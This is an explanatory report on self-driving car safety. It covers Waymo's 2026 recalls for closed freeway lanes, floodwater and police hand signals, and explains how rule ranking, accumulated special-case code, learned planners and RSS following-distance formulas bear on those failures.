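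The right comparison is violations per encounter with a signalling bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's answers would supply most of the data missing on its side of the comparison.

The critics also argue that people learn from their mistakes. About 98% of drivers ticketed in Austin during the first semester did not receive a second ticket. This is weak evidence of learning, because if only about 1% of cars get a ticket in a semester, most ticketed drivers would avoid a second one even if the first had taught them nothing. "The Waymos were not learning," Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026). He was right about the fleet. Cars running the same software share its faults, and Waymo kept operating them during school bus hours after it knew about the problem.

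Waymo also pointed to its overall safety record, including far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman replied that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, most of that record came from different software and could not have predicted them. Waymo says the August release introduced a fault that earlier versions did not show, which supports his point.

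He would judge a robotaxi by whether it is at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, so a good average safety record would not excuse passing school buses. Until Waymo could meet that standard, he wanted it to treat stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the ADS is meant to work. One of his suggestions was that the cars assume every stopped school bus is loading or unloading, whatever its lights show. The cars would sometimes wait for an empty bus, but they would not drive past a stopped bus because the ADS misread its lights or a remote agent gave a wrong answer about them.

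## Waymo robotaxis in closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo's robotaxis had been driving at speed into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Six months after its school-bus recall, the company said a possible cause was a mistake similar to one behind that recall. It had traced part of the school-bus problem to two rules in the wrong order.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said at the time that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there. Construction and police activity both caused trouble for the robotaxis within a year.

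### Thirteen events and a recall

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had not recognised the signs, although the road authorities had planned these closures in advance. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures that included improving the cars' awareness of closures.

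On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed off the adjacent lane. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its systems capable of driverless freeway driving.

The thirteen events happened on only three dates. Waymo doesn't say whether the seven Bay Area cars encountered the same closure, but they ran the same software, so one confusing layout could account for several events. The software may therefore have failed in far fewer than thirteen different situations.

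Waymo said the cause was the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company did not name the other hazards.

Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo addressed both causes by installing software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. The company also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and to let remote assistance staff do more to help a car that has entered one.

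### How a rulebook ranks rules

Waymo has not published how its planner weighs a closed lane against other hazards. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method of ranking rules that its authors used at the self-driving company nuTonomy, and this method makes the difficulty easier to see.

In a rulebook, each rule r gives every possible course of events x a score r(x), which measures how badly x violates the rule. A score of zero means no violation. The rules also have an order of priority, which can be partial, meaning that engineers can leave some pairs of rules unranked. A path x is at least as good as a path y if

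for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

A path may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. The planner picks a path that no other path beats. If every path breaks some rule, the planner still picks the least bad one.

Suppose a car is doing 60 mph on a freeway with a lorry close behind and traffic in the lane to its right. Cones close the lane to its left, and the car's sensors show that nobody is in it. The road ahead is blocked by either a cardboard box 80 metres away or a steel beam that the car detects only at 40 metres. A police officer may also be waving traffic into the closed lane. The scores are invented.

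| Path | Hazard score, box | Hazard score, beam | Metres in closed lane | Disobeys an officer waving traffic into the closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive between the cones | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Carry on in lane | 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Braking for the box has a small hazard score because the lorry might hit the car from behind. Braking for the beam is much worse because the car would still hit it at about 28 mph when braking at 7 m/s².

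Suppose no officer is present and the hazard rule ranks above the closed-lane rule. The car then drives between the cones to avoid either the beam or the box. That is reasonable for the beam, but for the box it means driving 100 metres through a work zone to avoid something the car could safely run over. If the closed-lane rule ranks higher, the car stays in its lane and correctly runs over the box, but it also hits the beam even though the lane beside it is empty.

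Neither order works in both cases, because a strict ranking ignores how badly each rule is broken. A half-point violation of the higher rule outweighs a violation of any number of metres of the lower one. Engineers can fix this example by splitting the hazard rule, so that serious hazards rank above closed lanes and minor hazards rank below them. The car then runs over the box and avoids the beam. But the split adds a rule and a threshold to the software, and it works only if the perception system can distinguish a box from a beam.

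Now the officer waves traffic around the box through the closed lane. If the police rule ranks below the closed-lane rule, the car stays out of the closed lane and runs over the box, so the police rule must rank higher. Ranking the police rule against rules about serious hazards is harder, because an officer might signal the car to stop when the lorry behind is too close to stop in time. If engineers leave those rules unranked, the rulebook ranks neither stopping nor continuing above the other. This shows that nobody has decided which the car should do, but the car still has to either stop or continue.

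Censi and colleagues proved that engineers can rank two previously unranked rules, or add a new rule below all the others, without reversing any preference the rulebook already has. That guarantee doesn't cover swapping two ranked rules. If Waymo's planner works at all like a rulebook, giving construction zones higher priority in June could have changed the car's behaviour in scenes it used to handle well, such as the one with the beam. Engineers could detect this only by running regression tests on many such scenes.

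### Why the two causes look alike

Suppose the car meets the cardboard box and drives between the cones. Someone watching from the next lane could not tell which of two causes produced the manoeuvre. The software may have known that the lane was closed but ranked avoiding the box above staying out of the closed lane. Or perception may have missed the cones, in which case every path scores zero metres in a closed lane, and the path between the cones is chosen under either ranking because it has the lowest hazard score.

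The two causes can be hard to separate even inside the software. Many planners add up penalties instead of using a strict order. The penalty for a closed lane might be

p × w × d

where p is the probability that the lane is closed, w is the weight engineers give to closures, and d is the distance driven in the lane. A planner that is 30% sure of the closure and uses a weight of 90 computes the same penalty per metre as one that is 90% sure and uses a weight of 30. Engineers could correct the car's choice by raising either number, so the fact that a repair works does not show which number was wrong.

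Waymo has the cars' logs, so its engineers could apply Wan and colleagues' replacement test by giving the planner a correct description of the closure. If the car still drove between the cones, the fault would be in the ranking. If it stayed out, the result could be ambiguous, as in the Tempe case.

There is little public evidence. The Phoenix events look like plain recognition failures, since Waymo's account of them mentions only signs that the cars did not recognise. The evidence for the Bay Area is one passenger's story. In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade told CBS News that during a ride in May the car drove into a construction zone with signs and lights, "and it sped up". This suggests a recognition failure, because a car that had recognised the zone would have had little reason to speed up. But this is a frightened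 passenger's recollection, and CBS News does not say whether the ride was one of the seven events on 18 May.

A detector that misses closure signs is inadequate even in isolation, but a ranking error, like the one with school buses, is an interaction failure.

### Slowing for floodwater without stopping

An earlier recall involved a similar choice between continuing and stopping, but with less doubt that the car had recognized the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

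The perception system had at least detected the water, so the fault lay in how the software responded. Waymo does not explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. One plausible reason is that stopping on them carries a higher risk of a rear-end collision, and slowing down looks like a compromise between that risk and the danger of the water. If the water is too deep, slowing down is a poor compromise because the car still enters it and can lose control.

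Waymo's interim remedy did not change this response. On the day of the incident, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain so that the cars would seldom face the choice. The remedy was quick, but it relied on predicting where the water would be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Some of those streets may have been slower roads outside the scope of the recall.

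### Eleven more incidents and a ban

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. These figures are from the company's recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

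The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A DMV spokesperson said this happened on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, but the three incidents that Waymo listed together took place on 9 November. Either there were two groups of three cars or one of the dates is wrong.

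The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break so that debris could be cleared from the road. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes a video in which the Waymo car speeds past stopped traffic and tries to get around the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles.

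The June update had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this improvement applied when the car detected that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of road with no cones or signs. If the software worked as Waymo described, the improvement would have had no effect on Interstate 280 unless the car mistook the scene for a construction zone.

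The ban covers both commercial rides and driverless testing. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets, and the company told CBS News it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

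### The November recalls

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they respond to police officers directing traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. The cars will stay off freeways until it has one.

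| Recall | Filed in 2026 | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | May | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E035 | June | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update in June |
| 26E086 | November | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
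| 26E087 | November | Failing to stay stopped for an officer's hand signal | 4,488 | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The recalls differ in scope, so the vehicle numbers do not simply reflect the fleet's growth. The June recall covered only fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a driver. The flood recall and both November recalls covered the fifth and sixth generations, and Rivers thinks each November recall included the whole driverless fleet.

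The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped fully at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

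If the rule to obey police applied only while the officer was visible, even giving it top priority could not have prevented this, because moving forward would no longer break the rule once the officer was out of view. Uber's software failed in a similar way in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's tracking history.

The obvious fix is for the car to store the officer's instruction, but engineers must then decide when the instruction expires. If it never expires, the car will block the intersection when the officer walks away without waving it on. The crash could happen again if the instruction expires after ten seconds and a long lorry blocks the car's view of the officer for longer than that. Waymo has not explained how its update handles this. It began installing the update in mid-September, four months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the late recall partly to discussions between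 Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### What the new incidents show about the June repair

The June repair did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. The thirteen events in spring occurred over 38 days and the eleven in autumn over 40, so the problem does not look much rarer. But nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and in its June report it mentioned "other events" that it did not count.

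The public accounts of the November recall describe cars entering and staying in closed lanes in unusual circumstances, but they give no cause and do not establish that the software still ranks hazards in the wrong order. The new ranking may work well while perception still misses some arrangements of cones. The ranking may also fail in combinations that the engineers did not test, or a later update may have introduced a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. The November recall includes sixth-generation systems, which Waymo had left out in June because they could not yet drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo has not said publicly whether any of them were involved in the autumn incidents.

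Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause of the failures, but it makes trips longer. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), to have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. To show that the cars can do both, Waymo would need to test perception and the planner together, in scenes where the closure is hard to recognise and something else on the road could prompt the car to enter the closed lane.

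## How special-case code builds up, and what learned planners change

Waymo's code is private, so outsiders cannot count its rules or see how the latest repair fits in with older ones. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, publishes the source code of its driving software, Apollo, and researchers have used it to study how special-case rules accumulate. Engineers add such a rule to handle one kind of situation, often as an exception to a more general rule. Most of the researchers' measurements are several years old and describe a style of software that companies are now moving away from, but they are still some of the best public evidence on the subject.

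### The code around a learned model

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined Apollo 5.0 in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* and found 28 learned models in a system of 621,324 lines of code. Hand-written code chooses which model to run, then filters and corrects its output.

Apollo's traffic-light software is an example. It looks up the light's position on its map, and a learned detector draws boxes around possible lights in that part of the camera image. Hand-written code then discards any box with an impossible negative area, and any box that overlaps another by 60% or more, because it is probably the same light. The code then picks one of three colour-recognition models, depending on whether the light is horizontal, vertical or square. If that model gives no colour a probability above 0.5, the code records the light as "black", meaning unknown. Finally, a tracker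 compares the result with earlier ones. If the light was clearly red just before and is now unknown, the tracker can restore the red. It also applies constraints, for example that a yellow light will not turn green in the next moment.

These steps make imperfect models usable, but they also tie the code to one version of a model. Suppose Baidu retrains the colour model, and the new version is right more often but less confident. It gives a dim red light a probability of 0.45, where the old one gave 0.6, so the threshold now turns a correct answer into an unknown. Peng and colleagues warn that failing to update the code along with the models may introduce bugs.

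Apollo's automated tests were unlikely to catch such bugs because they executed only 13.3% of the branches in the code. Coverage was considerably higher for perception, which developers said they put extra effort into testing because so much else depends on it. The SafeDrive experiments found that even tests that execute every branch can miss most interaction failures.

Later versions kept the same basic structure. *Moving Forward* (2024) describes Apollo 9.0 as a modular system that still finds a traffic light and recognises its colour in separate steps. *Towards ML Integration* (Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) notes that a self-driving car's perception software can easily contain more than 30 learned models, while the usual engineering methods treat models one at a time.

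### How one exception leads to another

A hypothetical example using the yellow-light constraint shows how special-case code builds up. Where yellow comes only before red, the constraint removes misreadings and does no harm. Suppose the company then starts testing in Britain, where lights show red and amber together just before green. The detector labels that display yellow, the tracker rejects the green that follows, and the car stays stopped at a green light, blocking the traffic behind it.

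Engineers add an exception that allows yellow to turn green if the light was red before. But a car that turns into the street while red and yellow are showing together has not detected the earlier red phase, so they add a second exception that accepts the green if it lasts two seconds. Elsewhere, low sun makes a yellow light look green for two seconds, so they add a third exception to limit the second.

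A year later, a new detector recognises red and amber as a separate display, so the rules no longer serve their original purpose. But by then the planning team has noticed that "yellow after red" means green is coming, and uses it to get the car ready to pull away. To delete the rules safely, an engineer would have to find every such use and retest every scene that led to an exception, while leaving them in place takes no immediate work.

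### What the bug studies counted

Bug records show how often developers repair software by changing its conditions. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware. Missing or incorrect conditions caused 50 of the 499 (10%), but 12 of the 42 that affected the car's speed (29%). The planner had 135 bugs, more than any other component, and accounted for 90 of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving.

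The most common cause of bugs was an incorrect algorithm, and repairing one changed 104 lines on average. Bugs in conditions usually took 20 lines or fewer to fix, which may be part of why adding a condition is an attractive repair.

The newest measurement is in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,331 bug fixes that the two projects had accepted by November 2023. Developers added a condition to handle a special case 147 times and changed an existing condition 123 times. The study's list of common repairs has no separate entry for removing a condition. That fits the idea that rules accumulate, but the evidence is weak. Some removals may have been counted as changes, and the study left out code cleanup, during which developers often delete old code.

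One of the Autoware fixes shows how a special-case rule can go wrong. The software received traffic-signal data from its own perception and from an external source. A rule was supposed to discard the perception data when it was too old, but the code discarded the external data instead and kept the outdated perception data. This could happen even if both sources were working perfectly. The repair replaced one variable name.

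By then the planner had 50 sub-modules in Apollo and 51 in Autoware. Repairs to how modules work together made up 12.4% of Apollo's repairs and 4.6% of Autoware's. The true shares could well be higher, because Chen and colleagues included only repairs that changed a single file, and fixing a conflict between two modules often means changing both.

### Ten conditions and 1,024 paths

Engineers often judge how hard code is to test by its cyclomatic complexity, a measure that Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. Draw a function as a diagram with N points, joined by E arrows that show which step can follow which. Its complexity is

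M = E − N + 2

For ordinary code, the cyclomatic complexity, M, equals the number of two-way decisions plus one. Ten if-statements in a row, each with an optional action, make a diagram with 21 points and 30 arrows, so M = 30 − 21 + 2 = 11.

If each of the ten conditions can be true or false regardless of the others, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through the code. The measure counts decisions, which gives little indication of how many combinations they produce.

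| Arrangement of ten conditions | Cyclomatic complexity | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|
| A list in which only the first true condition takes effect | 11 | 11 |
| Ten independent if-statements in a row | 11 | 1,024 |
| The same ten if-statements, one in each of ten functions that run in turn | 2 for each function | 1,024 |

The last row matters most for driving software. Splitting a long function into short ones makes each easier to read and test and lowers every complexity score, but it removes none of the combinations. Two rules in different functions can conflict even if both functions have excellent scores.

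A function can stay within the usual complexity limits and still have thousands of paths. NASA guidance warns that a complexity above 15 makes it difficult to check all critical paths, but a function with a complexity of 15 can contain 14 independent conditions and 16,384 paths. The safety consultancy exida lists a separate limit of 80 paths, which a function with seven independent conditions would exceed. Car software often goes well beyond such limits. *Influence of Software Complexity on ISO/IEC* reports modules far above a theoretical complexity limit of 30.

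Path counts can also be too high, because many paths in real code are impossible. A traffic light can't be red and green at once, for example. But driving software runs the same code many times a second and carries information from one run to the next, so two successive runs of the ten if-statements allow more than a million combinations. Testers could still execute every branch with two tests, one with all ten conditions true and one with all ten false.

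Feabhas' *Code Quality* (2018) points out that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, repeatedly calls for low complexity. In *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (2019), Tabani and colleagues measured how far Apollo followed the standard's recommendations on software design, implementation and testing. They were concerned that driving software is larger and more complex than other software in a car, and that much of it was not written for safety-critical use.

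Members of the same group then tried to measure how much time and memory Apollo uses, which the standard also requires. In *En-Route*, Alcon, Tabani and colleagues report that they ran Apollo's perception software under a standard profiling tool for 24 hours and it made no progress. Even a message placed at the earliest possible point never printed. They suspected libraries whose source code they could not read. They also found that techniques meant to make Apollo easier to develop and maintain created hidden dependencies between its processes, which the available tools did not capture.

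### Debt in learned systems

Programmers call this kind of burden technical debt. A shortcut saves work now but creates more work later, whenever someone has to work around it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that learned models make the debt worse. They worked at Google and wrote about machine learning in general, but their account fits driving software well.

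A learned model weighs all its inputs together, so if one input changes, the best weight for every other input may change too. This is known as the "changing anything changes everything" principle. Engineers therefore can't improve one input and assume the rest of the model will behave as before.

They also described correction cascades. Instead of retraining a model that nearly solves its problem, a team adds a second model that learns to correct the first. Another team then corrects the second model's output. Eventually, an improvement to the first model makes the whole system worse, because the later corrections compensate for errors it no longer makes.

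Hand-written corrections can do the same. Suppose the detector places stationary lorries two metres too close, so a car meant to stop three metres behind them stops five metres behind. The planning team subtracts two metres from the planned gap for lorries, and the car stops in the right place. Later, the perception team corrects the detector, which then scores better on every measure the team uses. The car now stops only one metre behind lorries, although both teams fixed a real fault.

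Old, unused code is another risk. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code had started running again. Apollo 5.0 let developers choose one of four camera-based obstacle detection models in a configuration file. Peng and colleagues worried that a developer might select an outdated one.

The debt also makes components harder to replace, even though separate modules are supposed to make this easy. In *Coupling Apollo with the CommonRoad Motion Planning Framework*, Wang, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) found that Apollo's complex structure hampered attempts to fit it with a different motion planner.

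### Training the planner instead of writing it

An end-to-end system avoids much of this code by learning to drive from examples. In the simplest version, engineers collect recordings of human driving. Each recording contains sensor data oᵢ and the path τᵢ that the driver took. A network f with adjustable weights θ proposes a path of its own, and training looks for the weights that minimise

Σ d(f(oᵢ; θ), τᵢ)

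where d measures the distance between the network's path and the driver's. Developers can add simulated driving, with rewards for good results, because imitation alone gives the network few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

Tesla adopted this approach for city streets with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which it released widely in early 2024. Despite the name, version 12 was a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise. According to Tesla's release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code.

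The main gain from a learned planner is that nobody has to rank the exceptions by hand. In October 2025, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the example of a large puddle covering the car's side of a narrow road. Entering the oncoming lane is normally a bad idea, but here the driver can see that it is clear for a long way. A strict ranking of rules would handle this poorly, as it did the closed freeway lane. A network trained on many examples of drivers going around puddles can learn how the depth of the water, the view ahead and the width of the road affect the choice.

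An end-to-end network can also use information that an interface would discard, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. If drivers respond to that, the network can learn to use it from the images without anyone defining a field for it.

### What becomes harder to find and fix

When a hand-written planner misbehaves, engineers can look for the lines of code responsible. In 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose software let them roll slowly through some all-way stops. The software allowed this only under certain conditions, such as a speed below 5.6 mph, and Tesla fixed the problem by disabling the function. A network that imitates human drivers may also learn to roll through stop signs, because people often do, but it has no such function to disable. Engineers have to remove clips of rolling stops from the training data, add more examples of full stops, or penalise rolling stops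 during training, and then check what else has changed in the network's driving.

Special cases can therefore reappear in the choice of training data. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, argued in 2024 that end-to-end training moves hand-written code into data preparation instead of eliminating it. Mobileye competes with Tesla and has a commercial interest in this argument, but the stop-sign problem supports it. Faults in the data are also harder to trace than faults in a rule. For example, if the software that reconstructs the recorded paths places them slightly too far toward the inside of bends at night, the network will learn to cut those bends, and nothing in the planner's code will look wrong.

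Retraining may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. If the old network fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 80, the new network may have fixed 70 of the old failures and introduced 50 new ones. Developers can't see this from the totals, so they have to compare the results scene by scene, and even that covers only the scenes in the test set.

These losses are smaller than they appear if the alternative is a planner with thousands of interacting conditions. An engineer who can read every line still can't predict what all the combinations will do. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when a change to prediction affected rules whose wording had stayed the same. Still, a reviewer can compare written rules before and after an update, and engineers can usually reverse a bad change to one rule without retraining everything else.

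Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that developers should be able to trace each requirement to the component that fulfils it. Car makers also buy many components from suppliers, who take responsibility for developing and certifying them. Tracing requirements and dividing responsibility in this way are both easier with a modular design than with one network that handles everything from the camera image to the path.

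Some developers try to keep the benefits of both designs by training perception, prediction and planning together while having the network produce a readable list of objects or a map of free space as an intermediate output. Elluswamy has said that Tesla's network can produce such outputs. They help engineers investigate a failure, provided the planner used them. A network could list a pedestrian correctly and still choose a path using other internal signals that omit the pedestrian.

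### Why designers keep a rule-based check

A separate checker can catch some of a learned planner's bad decisions without explaining them. The planner proposes a path, and a simpler program tests whether that path would hit a known object, run a red light or need more grip than the tyres have. If the path fails, the car uses a fallback, such as braking in its lane. The checker doesn't have to work out how to drive well, so it can be much shorter than a full hand-written planner.

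How much the checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through about once every million miles. But suppose 20% of the planner's dangerous paths occur because the cameras missed an object, and the checker uses the same cameras. It will miss all of those, along with 1% of the rest, so a dangerous path gets through about once every 48,000 miles. In that case, giving the checker its own data source, such as radar or lidar, could help more than improving its rules.

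A checker may also brake for false alarms, the concern that led Uber to suppress emergency braking. Its rules can accumulate exceptions too. For example, a rule against crossing a solid line will leave the car stuck behind a broken-down van, so engineers add an exception for stationary vehicles, and then another for vehicles only waiting in a queue. The checker stays manageable only if its designers limit it to a few serious dangers and leave ordinary driving to the planner.

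### How far companies have moved by 2026

Waymo has abandoned much of the old modular style, but its system is not a pure end-to-end design because it keeps an explicit object list and a separate check on each path. In its recall reports from 2025 and 2026, Waymo still describes one behaviour taking priority over another, without making clear whether those priorities are hand-written rules or were learned by a model in training.

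Baidu has moved in the same direction. In May 2024, it announced Apollo ADFM, a large foundation model for driverless cars. The public code that Peng and colleagues studied is therefore a poor guide to what Baidu's robotaxis run today, but it is still useful evidence of how the older style developed.

In January 2026, Nvidia, which supplies driving software to Mercedes-Benz, described a two-part design for the new Mercedes CLA. An end-to-end network does the main driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail. Engineers who build a car this way have to decide, as Uber and Volvo eventually did, which system takes priority when their braking decisions conflict.

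## Writing a specification when perception is uncertain

A rule-based check on a learned planner needs exact rules. Engineers have a formula for a safe following distance and a proof that it prevents rear-end collisions. But the formula needs the speed of the car ahead, which comes from perception, and nobody has found an equally exact rule for perception.

### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of several common-sense driving rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind. All three researchers worked at Mobileye.

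The formula assumes a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time
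- b_min is the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it starts to brake and another 32 metres while braking. The front car stops in about 14.1 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of about 25.7 metres.

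Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which starts this response whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal theorems for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two heading towards each other.

The choice of b_max is a compromise. If engineers assume that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap grows to almost 40 metres, which few drivers leave in city traffic. If they set b_max too low, the proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted these values set by regulation because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

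Suppose perception misreads the front car's speed as 17 m/s. The formula then requires only 21.7 metres, four metres too few. If the rear car keeps exactly that gap and the worst case happens, it hits the front car at about 20 km/h. The planner has followed the rule and the proof is still valid, but the speed used in the formula was wrong.

### Wrong numbers and unclear categories

The misread speed is a measurement error. The front car has a true speed, and a better sensor would measure it more accurately. Engineers can also allow for the error. If the reading is never more than 2 m/s too high, the planner can subtract 2 m/s from every reading. When the reading is correct, the car then keeps a gap of 29.2 metres instead of 25.7, so the protection adds 3.5 metres.

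A road user's category can be unclear even when every measurement is perfect. A person pushing a bicycle, like the one Uber's software kept reclassifying in Tempe, has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, and may start riding within seconds. RSS still needs a category because it uses different values for different road users. For a person standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second delay and an acceleration of at most 2 m/s², so cars must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away. A person about to ride off needs more room than that.

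A specification also has to say when traffic cones close a lane. An unbroken row of cones does, and one cone lying on its side probably doesn't. If road workers start with the full row and remove the cones one by one, the lane is open at some point, but no single removal clearly opens it. Even if a lidar could measure the position of every cone to the centimetre, those measurements wouldn't settle whether the lane is open. Somebody has to choose a threshold, such as a largest gap between cones, and the car will then treat two nearly identical scenes in opposite ways. Engineers can make the change less abrupt by having the car slow down in doubtful cases, but they still have to specify which cases are doubtful.

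A small measurement error can also put an object in the wrong category. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must immediately start braking at 3 m/s². If the vehicle is on the roadside, the car can carry on. The two positions might be only five metres apart, less than 3.5% of the distance, so a sensor specification that allowed 5% errors would allow the car to confuse them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore recommend measuring sideways position relative to the lanes instead of as a percentage of the distance to the object.

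These problems also arise without machine learning. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers should separate the uncertainty of an open world from the difficulties of learned models. A hand-written cone detector would still require a decision about when a lane is closed. Learning adds a component whose billions of calculations no engineer can follow, and whose output may change sharply after a slight change in the image.

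### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not a formula over pixels

In lane keeping, the safety rule concerns the car's position, which the system has to estimate from an image. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes a system in which a network, LaneNet, finds the pixels that belong to lane markings, and another routine fits curves through them. The system then outputs the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. A safety rule for these outputs is easy to write: the distance from the centre must stay below half the lane's width.

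LaneNet takes an image of 512 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 393,216 values in total. If each value can be any of 256 numbers, the number of possible images has more than 900,000 digits. A formula for "this image contains a pedestrian" would have to classify all of them correctly.

Suppose an engineer tries to specify what a person looks like, starting with an upright shape that has a head and two legs. This leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a child half hidden by a bin and anyone in a long coat, and it includes statues and the life-size people in advertisements on the sides of buses. The engineer can add exceptions, but the same person also produces different pixels at noon, at dusk and through a wet lens. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody can formally describe which images a camera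 might record for a given scene.

Developers use machine learning where nobody could write down the rules. The model gets its rules from examples instead, as Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) point out in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*.

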